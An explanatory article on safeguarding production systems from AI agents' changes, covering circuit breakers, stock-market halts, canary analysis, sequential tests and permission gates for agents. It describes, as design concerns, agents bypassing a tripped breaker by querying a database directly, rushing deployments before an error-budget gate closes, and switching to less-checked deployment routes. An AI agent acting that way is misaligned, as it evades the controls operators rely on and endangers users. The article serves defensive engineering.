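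An agent's alternative routes are harder to block. Programmers usually decide in advance what ordinary software will do when a breaker opens. In Fowler's examples, a shop might queue a card payment for later, or a page might show slightly old data. An agent, however, can choose an alternative as it works. If its log-search tool returns an error, an agent with command-line access might query the same database directly, bypassing the breaker and adding to the load.

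AWS describes retrying without a cutoff as a mistake, but it also recommends giving agents alternative tools with equivalent capabilities. An alternative helps if it uses a different service, but if both tools rely on the same failing database, the agent can keep sending it requests after the breaker cuts off the first tool. The breaker should therefore sit directly in front of the database, so that every request passes through it. For changes to production, the equivalent is an enforcement point that covers every tool and credential the agent could use.

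### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Agents may also react before a breaker trips. If they can see that a service is "degraded", they may infer that a cutoff is near and hurry to finish their work. Stock markets are a useful comparison because they also have circuit breakers, and researchers have studied how traders respond to them.

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts are meant to slow panic selling.

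*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a theoretical model to show that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier. Their trades can make prices more variable and amplify existing price movements. Researchers call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price. In a version of the model with a main market and a smaller one, traders move to the smaller market, and prices there become more variable.

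China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm the danger. Its new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The breaker closed the market early on January 4, the first day it was in effect. On January 7, the first halt began at 9:42 a.m., according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016), and the market closed for the day at around 10. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the market had been open for 13 minutes. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

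Fortune (2016) reported that China's securities regulator denied the breaker was the main reason for the slump, but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts told the magazine that the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further drop of two percentage points would prevent sellers from trading until the next day.

In *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, Xiang and Lu (2023) analysed more than 30 million observations from these two days' trading. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a trigger, and the effect was stronger for the all-day halt than for the 15-minute one. That fits the theory, since a longer halt gives traders more reason to sell before it starts.

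*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a breaker. In the model, investors who fear being stuck with shares during a halt sell beforehand, and the price has to fall to attract buyers. The fall brings the halt closer, which makes others more eager to sell. In US data from 2013 to 2020, trading and volatility increased when the market neared a threshold, as the model predicts. But markets are often volatile during steep falls anyway, so the data alone don't establish that the breaker caused the increase. The model also suggests that a breaker can leave investors better off overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

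Evidence from March 2020, when US markets halted four times, counts against a magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group found no support for one at the 7% or 13% decline thresholds. On March 11, the index fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%. The index fell further after each of the four halts but never reached 13%. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts.

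Both groups have an interest in the halts because exchanges run them. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market opening, including one after a single second, so traders had little time to react during the session. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which has never been reached.

The findings may differ partly because the circuit breakers were designed differently. China's triggers were two percentage points apart, whereas the first two US triggers are six points apart and stop trading only briefly. In 1997, the US had a problem similar to China's when a halt after a 4.5% fall was followed within an hour by another at about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds, partly because setting them so low and close together may have added to the selling.

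### Would agents rush too?

An agent with a deadline could have a similar reason to hurry. If it can see that the error budget is nearly gone, it may deploy its remaining changes before the gate blocks them, when the service can least tolerate a failure. Agents that use the same model and read the same signal might all do so at once. Some could also switch to a deployment route with fewer checks, as traders in Subrahmanyam's model move to another market.

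The feedback is probably weaker for code changes than for share sales, because most changes do no harm, while large sales push the price down. In the earlier example, 50 changes used an average of only two minutes of the error budget, though a rush of that size could still close the gate if little budget remained. Calls to an overloaded service are more like share sales, since every extra call adds to the load.

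Traders can also lose their own money in a halt, while an agent loses nothing if its change waits until morning. Whether an agent hurries depends on its training and instructions, and the trading studies can't show whether it will. An organisation can reduce the pressure to hurry by saving agents' unfinished work and extending their deadlines during a block. It can also hide the exact readings from agents, though they might infer them from error messages or public status pages.

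Some of the advice on trading halts still applies. Hui Chen, a researcher on the US study, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that tight thresholds are likely to backfire in a normally volatile market. A health gate should likewise allow for a service's normal fluctuations. Chen also recommends looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. A health gate could check whether users can complete a purchase as well as whether an error count has passed a limit.

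A governor protects more directly against a rush. If agents can never make more than five changes an hour, they can't push through fifty when they see that the gate is about to block them.

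## How does a staged rollout judge whether a change is healthy?

A staged rollout tests one change at a time, whereas freezes and circuit breakers usually respond to the health of a whole service, whatever caused the problem. The new version first goes to a small share of users, usually as a canary release, and spreads only if their part of the service stays healthy. Progressive delivery adds larger stages, each of which must look healthy before the next begins. An agent can therefore start a deployment without having the power to finish it.

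### A canary release step by step

Suppose that a shop's website receives 20 requests a second, and an agent has rewritten part of the checkout code. A canary release might go like this:

1. The deployment system starts a few servers with the new version (the canary) and sends them a random 5% of requests, or one a second.
2. It starts the same number of servers with the old version (the baseline) and sends them another 5%. The other 90% of requests go to the existing servers.
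3. Over the next few hours, the monitoring system records errors, response times and other metrics separately for the two groups.
4. The deployment system compares the groups. If the canary looks no worse, the new version moves to the next stage. If the canary is clearly worse, the system rolls the change back. If the result is unclear, it can hold the canary at 5% and collect more data, or ask an engineer.

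Sending only a small share of traffic to a new version limits the damage if it is faulty. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. If the fault takes 30 minutes to catch, a service with a 99.9% SLO would lose the equivalent of 0.3 minutes of full outage, or 0.7% of its monthly error budget. Releasing the same version to everyone would cause the equivalent of six minutes of full outage, or 14% of the budget.

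A one-point rise in the error rate can be hard to notice among a service's other errors, so the monitoring system has to report each version separately. Google also recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor use is weaker because it can rise without affecting users.

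Companies move through the later stages at different speeds. According to paddo, Vercel rolls a change out to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon takes most of a week to go from one machine to all its regions.

### Why the baseline is a fresh copy

Traffic changes from day to day, so yesterday's figures are an unreliable baseline for the canary, though using them would take fewer resources. If a team releases on a Monday, it would be comparing Monday's traffic with Sunday's, and a rise in errors might come from the new version or from the extra visitors.

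Comparing the canary with the existing servers solves that problem but leaves another. Those servers may have been running for days, so they already hold frequently used data in memory. If they answer in 40 milliseconds and the canary takes 60, the new code may be slower, or the canary may not have loaded that data yet. If a fresh copy of the old version also takes 60 milliseconds at first, the new code is not the cause. *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, therefore recommends using such a copy as the baseline, with the same start time, size and type of traffic as the canary.

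Comparing the canary with even a good baseline can miss a fault if the two share other systems. If the canary overloads a database that both use, both slow down and the difference between them stays near zero. Google recommends also checking absolute limits, such as the service's SLO.

### How many requests a canary needs

Errors are partly random, so a small canary can miss a real fault. Engineers can calculate in advance how much traffic they need. They choose a significance level (the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good, commonly 5%) and a power (the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, commonly 80%).

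If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one, the number of requests in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise in errors from 0.1% to 0.2%:

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

In 23,500 requests, the old version would produce about 24 errors and the new one about 47. The gap between the two counts varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 8.4 errors, so the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations. The alarm goes off when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which would happen 80% of the time.

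At one request a second in each group, the canary would take six and a half hours. The time depends heavily on how small a fault the team wants to catch:

| Rise in errors from 0.1% to | Requests per group | Time at 1 request a second | Time at 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 19 days | 4.6 hours |

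A staged rollout can detect fairly small faults within minutes on a busy service, but only large faults in a reasonable time on a quiet one, however good the software is.

### How Kayenta compares two versions

Kayenta is a canary analysis tool that Google and Netflix released as open source in 2018. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, the tool grew out of Netflix's internal system and works with Spinnaker. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes Kayenta's default method, which compares each metric using the Mann-Whitney U test.

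The test pairs every canary reading with every baseline reading. Suppose the baseline's response times over three minutes are 100, 102 and 105 milliseconds, and the canary's are 104, 108 and 110. The canary is slower in eight of the nine pairs, whereas it would be slower in about half if the two versions were equally fast. The test estimates the slowdown as the median of the nine differences, which is 5 milliseconds. Because the test depends on how the readings rank, one extreme value has little effect, and the data need not follow a bell curve.

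Kayenta then calculates a 98% confidence interval for the difference. It flags the metric only if the whole interval is more than a quarter of the estimated difference away from zero, or 1.25 milliseconds here. Users can also set a minimum increase, such as 20%. With only three readings per group, the interval would be too wide for Kayenta to flag anything. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings per metric and suggests starting with a three-hour canary.

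A pass is weak evidence that a change is healthy, because sparse or noisy data makes a pass more likely. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, over the user's 20% limit, but the canary passes because the readings vary too much. A health gate should therefore require a minimum amount of data before it lets an agent's change proceed.

Kayenta combines the metrics into a score out of 100. Suppose that errors have a weight of 50 and all four error metrics pass. Response times have a weight of 30 and three of four pass, while memory and processor use have a weight of 20 and two of four pass. The score is:

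50 × 100% + 30 × 75% + 20 × 50% = 82.5

Spinnaker suggests stopping the canary as soon as any hourly score falls below 75 and requiring at least 95 in the final hour. In a three-hour canary, a score of 82.5 would let the canary continue after the first or second hour but fail it after the third.

An average can hide a serious fault. If 20 metrics have equal weight and one fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes. Users can mark a metric as critical, so that the whole score drops to zero if that metric gets significantly worse.

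Missing data causes similar trouble. By default, Kayenta leaves out any metric with no data, and fails the canary if at least half of the metrics have none. Users can instead count missing readings as zero, which makes sense for error counts. But a canary that crashed before it could report any errors would then appear to have none.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Engineers look at the results early to avoid waiting six hours to find out that a release is broken. But the 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check at a time chosen in advance. Each extra check makes it more likely that random variation will cross the threshold at least once.

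The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation from medical trials, where researchers are also tempted to check results repeatedly. Ten checks of accumulating data raised the false alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. That is less than the 40% expected from ten independent checks, because each check reuses data from earlier ones. McPherson showed that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each check would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

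That correction works when a team plans the number of checks. But automated rollouts may check after every request, and *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that repeating an ordinary test indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm. The paper recommends a sequential test, which keeps its false alarm rate however often someone checks.

The test divides the probability of the data if the versions differed, averaged over a range of possible differences, by the probability of the data if the versions were the same. For a 5% false alarm rate, it raises an alarm only when this ratio reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. When the versions are the same, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how many games they play.

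Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix had been checking Kayenta's results repeatedly to catch faults early. The researchers simulated 100 canaries with no difference between the versions and tested after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 per group. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the canaries, while their sequential test raised none.

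The method compares the full range of readings as well as the average, because a few very long waits can drive viewers away while barely changing the average. It draws a band of uncertainty around each version's readings and raises an alarm when the bands no longer overlap. To stay valid at every moment, the bands have to be wider than for a single check, about twice as wide at 10,000 readings.

In two real canaries at Netflix, the method detected a drop in successful playback after 11 seconds and a slower start to videos after 65 seconds. The previous approach would have taken at least 30 minutes. These are two chosen successes, so they don't show how often the method misses faults. Lindon and Kallus have since developed a similar test for counts of events such as crashes and support calls, in *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*.

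This flexibility requires more data. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, a guide from a company that sells testing software, puts the increase at a few percent for a planned number of checks and up to 50% for continuous checking. In the earlier example, 50% more would mean about 35,000 requests in each group, or nearly ten hours.

Sequential tests also save more time on bad changes than on good ones. A severe fault can trigger an alarm within seconds, but a few seconds without an alarm are little evidence that a change is healthy. To promote a change early, the system still needs enough data to rule out any fault the team considers important.

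### Microsoft's Gandalf

A canary comparison works best when only one thing is changing. By 2020, Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received more than one a day. When faults appeared, engineers first had to work out which deployment had caused them.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's system for checking whether deployments are healthy. One part of the system checked for faults every five minutes, using data from the hour before and the hour after each deployment. A slower part ran every hour over 30 days of data, to catch faults that took longer to appear. The system grouped similar error messages, predicted how often each group should occur, and investigated when the actual number was more than four standard deviations from the prediction.

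To find the cause, each fault "voted" for updates that had reached the same server before it and "vetoed" updates that arrived afterwards. Gandalf added up the votes (P) and vetoes (B) across all servers, and calculated for each update:

log[(P − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1)]

An update with 30 votes and two vetoes would score log(29 ÷ 3), or about 2.3. With 28 vetoes, it would score −2.3, because the fault had been almost as common before the update. Faults within an hour of an update counted eight times as much as those more than three days after it. Gandalf also checked whether the fault occurred mainly on servers that had received the update. A classifier trained on past deployments then decided whether the damage was serious enough to stop the rollout.

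In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on Azure's host machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could still have got through.

For the services that manage those machines, the paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall over more than 1,200 regional deployments. The precision matches the paper's counts, since two of 39 alarms were false, but the recall seems too high. Recall normally means the share of bad deployments that a system catches, and Gandalf caught 37 and missed two, which would be about 95%. The 99.8% figure looks more like the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing.

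Gandalf's users also had to learn to trust its warnings. When Gandalf stopped one update early in the rollout, the responsible team insisted that the errors were unrelated to the update, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update was the cause.

### What has followed Gandalf

Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* later described Gandalf as one part of a wider set of monitoring tools. The most detailed recent account of such a system is *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Service Health Checker. Every code and configuration change at Meta must pass this checker, which compares updated servers with unchanged ones and applies fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate. If a check fails, most deployment systems roll the change back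 automatically.

False alarms were the main drawback of Meta's health checks. They delayed other deployments and led engineers to ignore the checks. Meta began measuring each check's accuracy and let engineers test new settings on 30 days of past data. In a year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and largely confirmed the figure. KL and colleagues give no overall figure for missed faults, so readers can't tell whether looser checks missed more of them.

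Most teams never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults helped more than improving the tools for writing custom ones. Agents' deployments will probably rely on the defaults too, unless someone writes checks specifically for them. Meta's system also runs the checks of services that depend on the one being changed, because a fault may appear there first.

### Cloudflare's configuration changes

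Canaries protect users only from the changes that go through them. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, released its software in stages but sent many configuration changes everywhere at once. Two of those changes caused global outages, one in November 2025 involving an oversized data file and one in December 2025 involving a control flag.

The company then began a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to give configuration the same staged releases as software, a method it called "health-mediated deployment". But on February 20, 2026, a change made as part of this program caused another outage.

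*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automatic task that began deleting every block of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Cloudflare tells other networks to route traffic for these blocks, called prefixes, to its servers. Staff used to remove unwanted prefixes by hand, until engineers wrote the task to do it instead. The task was meant to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion, but the request left a value blank, so the server returned every customer prefix.

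The new release was in place at 17:46 UTC, and the deletions began ten minutes later. An engineer stopped the task at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total. About 800 were back by around 20:20, but the others had also lost their service settings, and Cloudflare finished restoring them at 23:03. The company gives the duration as six hours and seven minutes, but its timeline covers an hour less.

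A canary of the new software might not have helped, because there was nothing abnormal to measure until the task ran, and deletions in the central database took effect across the whole network immediately. Cloudflare was building a system to release such data in stages and restore earlier versions quickly, but was not yet using it. The task deleted prefixes gradually, which gave staff time to save the other three-quarters. Tuber and Trumic's list of planned remedies includes a circuit breaker, similar to Reddit's governor, for unusually fast or broad deletions.

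In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the program was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and automatically rolls the changes back if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for data files and control flags like those behind the 2025 outages. Software that receives configuration it can't read now keeps using the last working version where possible. Updates to Workers, the company's service for running customers' code, go out in stages, starting with customers on free plans.

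Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented the two 2025 outages, which is plausible because a gradual release would have exposed both faults on a small part of the network. The announcement doesn't report how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped or how many harmless ones it has blocked.

### When agents produce many more releases

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because one can affect another's readings. With three-hour canaries, a service could release eight times a day. If agents and people produced 50 changes a day, as in the earlier error budget example, each change's canary would get less than 29 minutes. If each group received one request a second, that would be about 1,700 requests per group. The canary could then reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.7%, but it would miss most smaller rises.

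A team could instead put several changes in each release. If 2% of changes are bad and each release contains six, about 11% of releases would include at least one bad change. These batches would be harder to debug and roll back, like the backlog after a freeze.

Running canaries at the same time avoids the queue but exposes more people to unproven versions. Five simultaneous canaries with 5% of traffic each would put a quarter of all requests on such versions. They would also make it harder to identify the cause of a fault in a shared database. Cloudflare already does this to some extent. In one week, it started more than 50 deployments of its Workers system, often before earlier ones had finished.

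The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of metrics. If a service uses 12 independent metrics and each has a 2% false alarm rate, about 22% of harmless releases will trigger at least one alarm. With 50 harmless releases a day, about 11 would do so. paddo reports that Stripe, a payments company, automatically rolled back 1,100 of 5,978 deployments (18%) of its payment software in a year. Stripe has not said how many of those were harmless.

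Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary canaries and fixed waiting times to become bottlenecks as agents write more code. They propose "adaptive progressive rollouts", which would use sensitive automatic checks to assess production continuously and at machine speed. The checks would also cover data-processing systems, to keep errors from spreading to programs that use the results. The proposal does not yet have a detailed design or test results.

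Faster analysis can remove unnecessary waiting, but it can't reduce the number of requests needed to detect a small fault. Li and colleagues noted that Gandalf would still have had to wait for evidence even if it could process data instantly. An adaptive rollout could save time by using sequential tests to stop bad changes early and by giving low-risk changes shorter canaries. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on testing unreleased code against live systems, notes that rollout systems increasingly use learned risk models to decide which changes to promote. The more rollouts rely on these models, the more damage a poor risk estimate would do, because the riskiest changes might get the least testing.

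### Harms that a canary can't show

Some faults appear only after the canary has ended. In one Azure deployment, servers began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after an update. Gandalf identified the right cause because it kept monitoring for 30 days. In another case, an update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate errors. When a later update failed because it needed the folder, Gandalf attributed the failure to that update instead of the earlier one.

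Other faults appear only under conditions that don't occur during the canary. A performance problem may occur only at peak load, so a canary that runs overnight would miss it. In October 2025, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic, was down for eight and a half hours even though Microsoft had used a staged rollout. According to paddo, valid settings that passed through two versions of the control system triggered a hidden bug.

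Damaged data may not cause any errors. A program can save the wrong price and report success, and the baseline may then read the same wrong price from the shared database. Rolling back the program would not repair the data. Netflix checks changes to its catalog data by counting how often viewers start a video, according to sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), a third-party summary of the company's work. This count can reveal a fault that stops people from watching, but not a wrong description that viewers ignore.

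Changes to AI products are similarly hard to judge, because a worse answer is not a software error. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes, including an instruction to write less. Its tests had not detected the problem. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer waiting periods, but paddo doubts that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours would reveal a problem that people complain about three weeks later.

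Rolling back a canary doesn't undo what it has already done. If a faulty version charges customers twice, a 5% canary in a shop with 100,000 customers could overcharge 5,000 of them. A rollback also can't unsend emails or restore deleted database columns. For database changes, paddo recommends adding the new structure first and keeping the old one for a while, so that the old version of the program still works.

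Finally, a change can do harm before its rollout begins. *FIRE* describes a system for code that is still under review but already sends test requests to shared live services. The system monitors the health of those services, tracks which errors come from the test and limits how many requests the test can generate. An agent that tests its own code against production would need similar limits, since a canary would start too late to prevent harm from the tests.

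## How does a gate turn health readings into permissions for an agent?

A health gate acts when an agent requests an action, earlier than a canary, which tests a change after some users have received it. The gate therefore needs a rule for turning readings such as an error rate or an open incident into a decision about the request. Google has published one of the more detailed designs for this.

### Google's autonomy levels

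Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade autonomy from L0 to L4, according to which parts of incident response a person still performs:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve a fix | Carry it out | Direct a multi-step response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
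| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

The biggest step is from L2 to L3. At L2, an agent can prepare a fix but needs a person's approval to carry it out. At L3, it can act without approval in specific, well-defined situations. An L4 agent could also handle an unfamiliar incident from start to finish and try other fixes if the first one failed. Google's AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and L2 for critical operations.

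Agents that make changes start at L2. Google promotes them only for particular kinds of incident, and only after their choices have matched answers verified by human experts often enough to be statistically significant. If the right fix is to roll back a program, for example, the agent has to name the exact program and version to match. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, since success at one class isn't evidence about another.

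An agent's level reflects its record over many incidents. Whether it can use that level today depends on a second set of checks.

### What Google checks before an action

Google's agents send their requests to a control system called Actus, which works roughly as follows:

1. Actus gives the agent a list of available tools, such as one for draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent can't run its own script instead.
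2. Actus fills in the details of the request and turns it into an exact plan.
3. A dry run predicts the plan's outcome and its blast radius (how much of the system it could harm) without changing anything.
4. Actus confirms that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress.
5. A risk check considers ongoing deployments, the error budget, open incidents and the time of day.
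6. If the request passes, Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking whether it worked.

Dry runs are good for catching actions with the wrong target. For example, a dry run of the Cloudflare cleanup task that began deleting customers' addresses would probably have listed every customer's addresses for deletion. Dry runs are less useful for faults that develop over time, such as a program that slowly runs out of memory.

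Each factor in the risk check can make the same action more dangerous. An ongoing deployment may be changing the servers that the agent wants to restart, and two simultaneous changes make a fault harder to trace. If the error budget is nearly used up, the service can have few more failures before it misses its reliability target. During an incident, engineers may already be working on the affected servers. The time of day affects both traffic and how many staff are available. Google hasn't published the weights or thresholds it uses.

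### How Google downgrades a request

If an agent asks to act at L3 but Actus finds a high risk score or an abnormal production state, it downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. In effect, the agent gets the lower of two levels:

permitted level = min(level the agent has earned, level that current conditions allow)

Suppose an agent has earned L3 for adding capacity. It can act alone while the service's readings are normal, but it needs approval if they become abnormal. An agent that has earned only L2 needs approval in both cases, because normal readings can't make up for a limited record.

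Downgrading is less disruptive than blocking because the engineer receives a finished plan and can approve it at once if the reading was a false alarm. But the extra approval requests arrive when engineers are busiest. If 30 agents each make two requests an hour and all lose L3 at the same time, engineers will receive one request a minute.

Two proposals take opposite approaches when human reviewers are busy. Devineni, in *Your Agent Acts Without Checking Your Error Budget*, suggests that an agent should act alone only if at least 20% of the error budget remains. If more than three requests are already waiting for approval, the agent should hold off, because nobody would be free to catch its mistakes. The gate in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead sends fewer decisions to engineers as their workload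 grows. Under heavy load, it sent them 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% under a fixed rule.

Devineni's rule suits an agent releasing a new feature, since an hour's delay does little harm. During an outage, a delay prolongs the failure, so the case for letting the agent continue is stronger. But the agent then has the least supervision when a mistake could do the most harm.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes adjusting autonomy continuously as the error budget rises and falls. The budget counts the agent's bad decisions as well as system faults. Both are reasons for caution, but a combined budget can hide which one caused a drop. An agent with a perfect record could lose its autonomy because of a network fault, and retraining it would not help.

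### Five actions in four states

A team could write its own rules as a table. The example below is for an agent doing routine development on a shop's checkout service, which has a 99.9% SLO. "Budget nearly spent" means that less than 10% of the monthly error budget remains, which is less than 4.3 minutes of full outage.

| Action | Healthy | Budget nearly spent | Incident open | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
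| Read logs | Alone | Alone | Alone, at a limited rate | Alone, at a limited rate |
| Restart one task | Alone | Alone | Approval | Approval |
| Deploy to a canary | Alone | Approval | Approval | Block |
| Deploy everywhere | Alone, after a canary passes | Block | Block | Block |
| Alter a database schema | Approval | Block | Block | Block |

Reading logs doesn't change the service, and the agent needs them most when something is wrong. Log searches are rate-limited because too many can overload a strained log database. If the logs contain customers' data, a fixed permission should control access to them, regardless of the service's health.

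A task is one running copy of a program. If the service has 20 copies, restarting one removes 5% of its capacity for a short time. An open incident makes the restart more dangerous, because the other copies may have no capacity to spare and the restart can erase evidence from the task's memory. A low error budget mostly reflects past failures, so it doesn't add to the danger.

In Google's example, a faulty canary used 0.3 minutes of the error budget, and the same fault deployed everywhere would use six. The checkout team has 4.3 minutes left, which would cover about 14 such canaries but not one full deployment of the fault. The remaining budget may be lower than 4.3 minutes, and it also has to cover failures from other causes, so a person should decide which changes are worth the risk. A canary can't test anything without health readings, and during an incident it is harder to judge because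 the old version may be failing too. GitLab still allows canaries during serious incidents, and requiring approval for them is a compromise between allowing and blocking them.

An agent needs approval to change a database's schema (its structure) even when the service is healthy, because deleting a column destroys data that rolling back the program can't restore. That risk wouldn't show up in health readings taken before the change.

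The blocked cells need an exception for urgent fixes, which a person should approve. An agent that resolves incidents needs a different third column. Google's control system, for instance, treats an open incident as the justification for acting.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage clusters of servers, has a similar table, but its columns are development, staging (a test copy of production) and production. In production, an agent can read freely, needs approval to change anything and can't delete anything. These permissions don't change during an outage. The design is therefore stricter than the checkout table when production is healthy, but it would let a person approve an ordinary deployment during an incident.

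### Worst reading or weighted score?

The service may be in two of these states at once, such as when an incident has used up most of the budget. The simplest rule is to apply the stricter column. *Deployment Gates*, from the documentation of the monitoring company Datadog, describes checks that work this way between the stages of a deployment. A team can combine several rules in one gate, and all of them must pass.

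A weighted score lets good readings offset bad ones, so it can hide one serious fault, as Kayenta's canary scores can.

Dai and colleagues give an example of the same problem when scoring the risk of an action. A network fault had cut off part of a payment service, and the action with the best record for that fault was a restart. Their system rated the restart from 0 to 1 on three risks:

- Blast radius: 0.52
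- Difficulty of reversing it: 0.59
- Uncertainty about the result: 0.38

The limit for irreversibility was 0.55, so the system rejected the restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The three ratings average 0.50, so applying the same limit to their average would have allowed the restart. The system drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

The worst-reading rule, by contrast, blocks too often because every extra reading adds another chance of a false alarm, as with canary metrics. Teams can reduce this by letting only a few readings block the agent, such as failed purchases or a serious incident. A combined score from the remaining readings could then determine whether the agent needs approval.

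Google's rule seems to combine the two methods, since either a high risk score or an abnormal production state is enough for a downgrade. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for running networks and computer systems, also separates the two, so that a better score elsewhere can't offset a failed mandatory check.

### How far to look through dependent services

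A checkout service may call a payment service, which calls a fraud checker, which calls a database. A gate that checks only the checkout service can miss a fault in one of the others that will soon reach checkout, but if it checks every service, it will nearly always find one that is unhealthy.

Suppose that each service calls three others, with no overlap, and that each has an open incident 1% of the time:

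| How far the gate looks | Services included | Time with at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
| The service itself | 1 | 1% |
| One step away | 4 | 3.9% |
| Two steps away | 13 | 12.2% |
| Three steps away | 40 | 33.1% |

At three steps, the gate would restrict the agent a third of the time, mostly because of faults unrelated to its work.

The gate also has to check the health of the services that call checkout, because a bad change to checkout would harm them. Meta's deployment checks already do this.

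A fixed number of steps is a crude limit, since a service may call one neighbour on every request and another once a day. Dai and colleagues instead estimate each action's reach from past data. Their model starts from a map of which services are connected and learns how much weight to give connections up to three steps from the target. It is trained on whether each service's response times, errors or load became abnormal within 60 seconds of past actions. The average of its predictions across all services is the action's blast radius.

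This method would miss harm that takes longer than a minute to spread. The model also relies on a fixed map, but in some systems the connections change within minutes. A team without enough data could start with the services one step away in each direction and add any that have caused trouble before.

### What should happen when readings are missing?

A gate that fails closed blocks an action when it can't get a reading, while a gate that fails open allows it. Datadog's alert-based rules fail closed because they treat "No Data" like an alert. This is a sensible default for deployments, since a crashed service may stop sending data.

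But if every gate depends on the same monitoring system, an outage there would stop all the company's agents, including any that could repair it. Requiring an engineer's approval is often better, because the engineer can look for other evidence. In the checkout table, the permissions in the "No reading" column depend on how much harm each action could do if the service were unhealthy. Log searches are allowed, restarting a task needs approval, and deployments are blocked.

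A team can also leave a gate open by forgetting to switch it from dry-run to active mode. In Datadog's dry-run mode, which is meant for trying out new gates, the gate records its real verdict but always sends a pass to the deployment pipeline, so failures don't stop deployments.

Old readings can be as misleading as missing ones. Elastic's *Agentic CI/CD*, a demonstration by a company that sells monitoring software, uses an AI agent to judge whether a group of servers is healthy enough for a deployment. The agent's query averages processor and memory use over the previous three hours. If processor use stayed at 20% for 170 minutes and then jumped to 100% for ten minutes, the average would be 24%, and the servers would pass the demonstration's limit of 25% while fully loaded.

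Datadog lets teams choose the period each reading covers, from one minute to two hours. A short period shows sudden changes sooner, but random variation affects it more because it contains less data. A gate can combine short and long periods, as Google's burn-rate alerts do. It can also treat readings older than a set limit as missing.

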